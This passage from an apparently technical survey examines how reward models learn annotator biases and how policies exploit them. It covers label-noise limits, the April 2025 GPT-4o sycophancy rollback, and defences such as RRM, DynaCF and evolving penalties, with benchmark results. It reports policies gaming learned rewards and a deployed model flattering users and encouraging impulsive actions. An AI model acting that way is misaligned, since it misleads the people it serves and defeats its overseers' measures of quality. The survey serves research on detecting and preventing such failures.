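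In another check, the flip weight predicted whether a separate reward model would disagree with a label, with an AUROC of 0.779. This reward model comes from the same Skywork family as the judge used for the win rates, so the two results could reflect the same preferences and support each other less strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge from a different developer, also preferred PLC-DPO to DPO, in 56.8% of 200 AlpacaEval comparisons, but it preferred ROPO to DPO almost as often, in 56.5%.

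A better policy could not remove the problem entirely. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true reward gap $d$ is known and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible test based on one annotation misclassifies the label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The error is 27% at a gap of one, 12% at two and 0.7% at five. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires gaps of at least about $\log n$. For 20,000 comparisons this is about 9.9, a gap at which the worse response wins only about once in 20,000 correct records. Few real pairs are so one-sided. Repeated annotation of the same pair would provide more evidence, but most preference datasets do not include it.

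RW-DPO's consistency theorem also assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction. This is usually true when labels are flipped at random, but may not be when the flips are concentrated on one kind of response. Luo and colleagues describe a case where a minority of flipped labels pulls ordinary DPO towards the wrong direction, and RW-DPO then stays near that direction. In simulations where 20% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO reduced the angle between the fitted and true reward directions from 24 to 22 degrees. With 40% wrong labels, the angle was about 58 degrees with or without the correction.

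Checked labels can break the circle because they provide evidence that the model did not produce. But they are not enough alone. In Pan and colleagues' tests, TrainRef had access to checked labels and scored only 0.002 to 0.012 higher than SelectiveRM, which did not. CleanRM gained more by using the checked labels to estimate where errors are common.

The checked labels also have to be more reliable than a second annotator's judgement. At a reward gap of one, two annotators who make no mistakes still disagree 39% of the time, so a single disagreement cannot show that the first label was wrong. Pan and colleagues suggest expert review or repeated annotation. Both can reveal careless clicks, but repeated annotation cannot reveal a bias that the annotators share.

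## Errors that run through the whole dataset

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that a single true reward produced the labels and that the reward model can represent it. If annotators consistently favour something unrelated to quality, such as length or flattery, the labels reflect a different reward, and a method that learns only from those labels will learn that reward.

### What more data does to a biased reward

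Suppose a concise answer is better than a long one by one unit of true reward, but annotators treat the extra length as worth 1.5 units. They then choose as if the long answer were better by 0.5 units, so it wins 62% of comparisons. Unbiased annotators would choose it only 27% of the time. The table shows the long answer's fitted lead when it wins exactly 62% of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Fitted lead | Standard error | Lower end of the 95% interval |
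|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.78 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

The long answer's true lead over the concise one is −1. With ten comparisons, a pessimistic method that uses the concise answer as its baseline would keep that answer, because the long answer's lead might still be negative. With 100 comparisons it would switch to the long answer, and more data would only make the switch look safer. Pessimism protects against the bias only while there are too few comparisons to show which answer annotators favour.

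Label revision does no better. Iterative data smoothing pulls the 38% of labels that correctly favoured the concise answer towards the incorrect majority, and methods for detecting wrong labels would flag the same 38%. With dynamic labels, an initial preference of 27% for the long answer rises to only 28% on a rare pair with $k=0.1$, but to 61% on a frequent pair with $k=100$.

The theorems still hold in this situation, but they describe the annotators' reward. Suppose that reward never differs from the true one by more than $b$, and a learned policy falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of a competing policy when both are judged by the annotators' reward. Judged by the true reward, it can fall short by up to

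$$\varepsilon+2b.$$

More data reduce $\varepsilon$ but leave $2b$ unchanged.

A reward model can also learn the wrong feature from correct labels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of preferred responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response. They prove that when quality and an irrelevant feature always rise and fall together in the data, no amount of ordinary training can establish which of them caused the preferences.

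Pessimism can in principle help with this second problem. If one reward function scores quality, another scores length, and both fit the labels equally well, the adversary in a maximin game can choose the quality function to penalise a policy that only writes longer answers. An ensemble might miss the ambiguity because all its members may learn to reward length, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all learned to reward lists.

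### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval, especially through flattery and agreement, at the expense of better answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

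According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly. OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop it. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval.

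This account resembles the long-answer example in two ways. The bias came from a general tendency among users rather than a few unlucky ratings, so more ratings of the same kind would probably not have corrected it. The new reward and the trial also both relied on approval from the same kind of people, so the trial was likely to share the reward's bias.

The match is incomplete, however. Users rated single responses instead of choosing between two. OpenAI also combined several rewards, at least one of which discouraged flattery, so part of the failure lay in how it weighted them. The update changed the use of memory and recent data as well, and OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback has a further problem, since a user may sincerely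 like an answer at first and regret it later.

### Changing what the comparisons teach

RRM adds comparisons in which irrelevant features hardly predict the winner. For each prompt, it takes the preferred and rejected responses from two other prompts. It labels both of the prompt's own responses as better than any of these off-topic responses, and labels any two off-topic responses as tied. Each original comparison can therefore produce eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties.

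Suppose 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones contain bold text. Across the nine comparisons with a winner, bold text then appears in 53% of the winners and 47% of the losers, so a reward model can no longer predict the winner well from bold text alone.

The original comparisons still favour bold text, though. A model could learn to check whether each response is on topic and prefer bold text when both are, which would fit the new comparisons too. RRM also covers only features that do not depend on the prompt. A model can recognise agreement with a user's mistaken opinion only when it sees that opinion, so responses borrowed from other prompts do little to remove a preference for such agreement.

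Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested RRM on a 9-billion-parameter model, where it raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then trained policies with DPO using the ordinary and the robust reward models. Using the robust one raised the policy's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and its MT-Bench score from 7.27 to 8.31.

Later methods make stronger assumptions about which features matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, which uses a causal model to generate new answers and assumes that the true reward depends only on an answer's causal attributes. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening the influence of relevant ones. Both methods rely on the developers' judgement about which features are relevant,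 which biased labels could not have provided.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of suspicious comparisons. It edits the preferred response to change its formatting, wordiness or tone but not its content. If the edit greatly changes that response's lead in the reward model's scores, the comparison gets less weight. For example, if the lead falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the weight drops from 1 to 0.5. The reduction is larger if the edited response loses its lead, but the weight never falls below 0.1.

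The test used RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons pair a good answer with a worse one that is longer and better formatted. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Even after this gain, the smaller model did no better than random guessing. Calculating the weights before training and keeping them fixed lowered accuracy to 38.5%, so the method depends on updating them during training.

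DynaCF cannot correct every kind of flattery, because an edit that preserves an answer's content also preserves its agreement with a mistaken user. Liu, Miao and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train policies against them.

### Restricting what the reward model can use

The reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compresses each response into 128 or 256 noisy numbers, written $s$, and calculates the reward from these alone. Training minimises

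$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s^+)-r(s^-)\big)+\beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s^+)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s^-)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression. The normal distribution $\mathcal N(0,I)$ contains no information about the response, so encoding a feature adds to the loss. The model keeps the feature only if it predicts preferences well enough to justify that cost. This design is called an information bottleneck.

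The bottleneck treats information as relevant if it helps predict the labels. It can remove details that help the model memorise a few examples, but if annotators consistently favour longer answers, length is a useful predictor and training favours keeping it. In the tests, policies trained on the compressed reward still wrote substantially shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary one, so the ordinary reward may have exaggerated whatever preference for length the labels contained.

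GPT-4 judged answers from policies based on Llama 2 7B. On helpfulness prompts, it preferred the policy trained with the compressed reward 58.5% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward 13.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. The advantage was less consistent when the ordinary reward had a KL penalty and the compressed one did not. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, the compressed-reward policy won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty described earlier, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

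An appendix to the paper shows when that distance penalty is equivalent to pessimism. The reward must be a weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ of fixed features, and both responses in every comparison must come from the initial model. If the features average zero and the two responses are independent, the matrix of feature differences used by pessimistic maximum likelihood is about twice the matrix $\Sigma_{\text{sft}}$ for the initial model's responses. The lowest reward in the confidence set is then the fitted reward minus a multiple of the distance penalty. The independence assumption is doubtful because two answers to the same prompt share a topic.

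Pessimism's main weakness also carries over through the equivalence. If annotators are biased, the confidence set surrounds the weights that explain their choices instead of the true weights. If they favour long answers, for example, the penalty can discourage answers far longer than the initial model normally writes, but it does little to stop a policy from always choosing the longest of that model's usual answers.

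Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the reward model in a different way. Their reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly a response shows feature $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that feature across all responses. Neither can be negative, and the training objective pushes most of them towards zero. Features cannot cancel one another out, which makes each one's contribution easier to inspect, and a feature with a weight near zero hardly affects any response.

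On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, an ordinary reward model chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between length and reward on these responses was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the new one. Duan and colleagues had not told the new model to ignore length. But it still learns which features to weight only from the labels, so a sufficiently consistent bias in the labels could survive.

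The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues optimised two policies with PPO and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points over the initial models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in their table imply average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Much of the 7.5-point gain comes from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%.

They also asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, the experts preferred the trained policy's answers 51% of the time and the initial model's 31%. But the two experts differed considerably, with one preferring the initial model's answer in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. The comparison also did not include a policy trained on an ordinary reward, so it cannot separate the benefit of the new reward model from that of preference training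 in general.

### Adding penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its errors as the policy discovers them. Every five training steps in their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to encourage and describes at most one new flaw in words. A smaller model then checks every response for all the flaws on the list, and the training reward becomes

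$$r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of listed flaws in }y).$$

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it. It can return if the behaviour does.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and creative writing. For counselling, the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences, and the policy was scored on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. For creative writing, the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories, and the policy was scored on a story-writing benchmark with a maximum of 100.

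| Task | Reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the learned reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". Similar habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

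Stopping training when the score peaked would have avoided the decline without any penalties, but the penalties also raised the peak score on both tasks. In counselling, the largest gain was in the category for repetitive and formulaic language, which many of the penalties target directly. The other four categories also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points over training without penalties.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons between responses that triggered no penalties and responses that triggered at least one, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the policy's exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

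Dynalize adds a language model's judgement that is not in the preference labels, so it can counteract a bias that most annotators share. This works only if the language model identifies the behaviour as a flaw. A model that tends to produce flattery may miss it in other responses, and one that applies a rigid standard of good counselling may penalise something psychologists value. Baldo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method responds to an exploit only after it has appeared in the policy's responses.

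### What the usual tests can detect

The table compares the tests used for the defences so far.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward model as the truth | Exploits caused by limited data or a limited reward model | Any bias in the larger model, because its score defines quality |
| Win rates from a model judge | Behaviour that the judge marks down | Behaviour that both the judge and the reward model favour |
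| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Failure to predict the same kind of label | Biases in those labels, and exploits that appear only under optimisation |
| Artificially flipped labels | Sensitivity to the kind of error that the researchers added | Biases already present in the original labels |
| Training without a KL penalty | Weaknesses that appear under strong optimisation | Whether the defence still helps alongside an ordinary penalty |

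In the example of the concise and long answers, unbiased judges would prefer the long answer 27% of the time. A judge with half the annotators' bias would prefer it 44% of the time, and a judge with their full bias 62% of the time. A policy that always writes long answers would therefore appear to succeed with the fully biased judge but not with the others.

Using judges from different developers reduces this risk. Because the model that proposed their penalties also scored the counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the conversations. Under all three judges, performance without penalties peaked and then declined. Late in training, scores averaged 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64 points higher with penalties. Length adjustment, as in the AlpacaEval results for POWER-DL, removes only one bias, which must already be known.

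A judge can also miss hacking because its instructions are too narrow. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, unnecessarily cautious or off topic. A fluent and relevant answer that flattered the user would have passed.

Held-out accuracy helps detect bias when the test set deliberately breaks the link between quality and the suspected feature, as RM-Bench's hard comparisons do for length and formatting. On an ordinary held-out set, a biased reward model gains accuracy by predicting biased labels. In Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment, accuracy on such a set did not show that a policy would exploit either version of the reward model.

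Removing the KL penalty makes exploits appear sooner, but showing that they are harmful requires a separate measure of quality. Removing the penalty can also make a defence look more useful than it would be in practice. For example, PET had a large advantage over the ordinary reward without the penalty, but this nearly disappeared when the ordinary reward was used with one.

Researchers can count particular behaviours throughout training without judging overall quality. Eisenstein and colleagues did this for lists and length, and Baldo and colleagues for stock openings and repeated words. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI began adding evaluations for sycophancy to its release process. These should make sycophancy easier to catch, but the new exploits in the retraining experiment suggest that developers will need to add to a list of known behaviours regularly.
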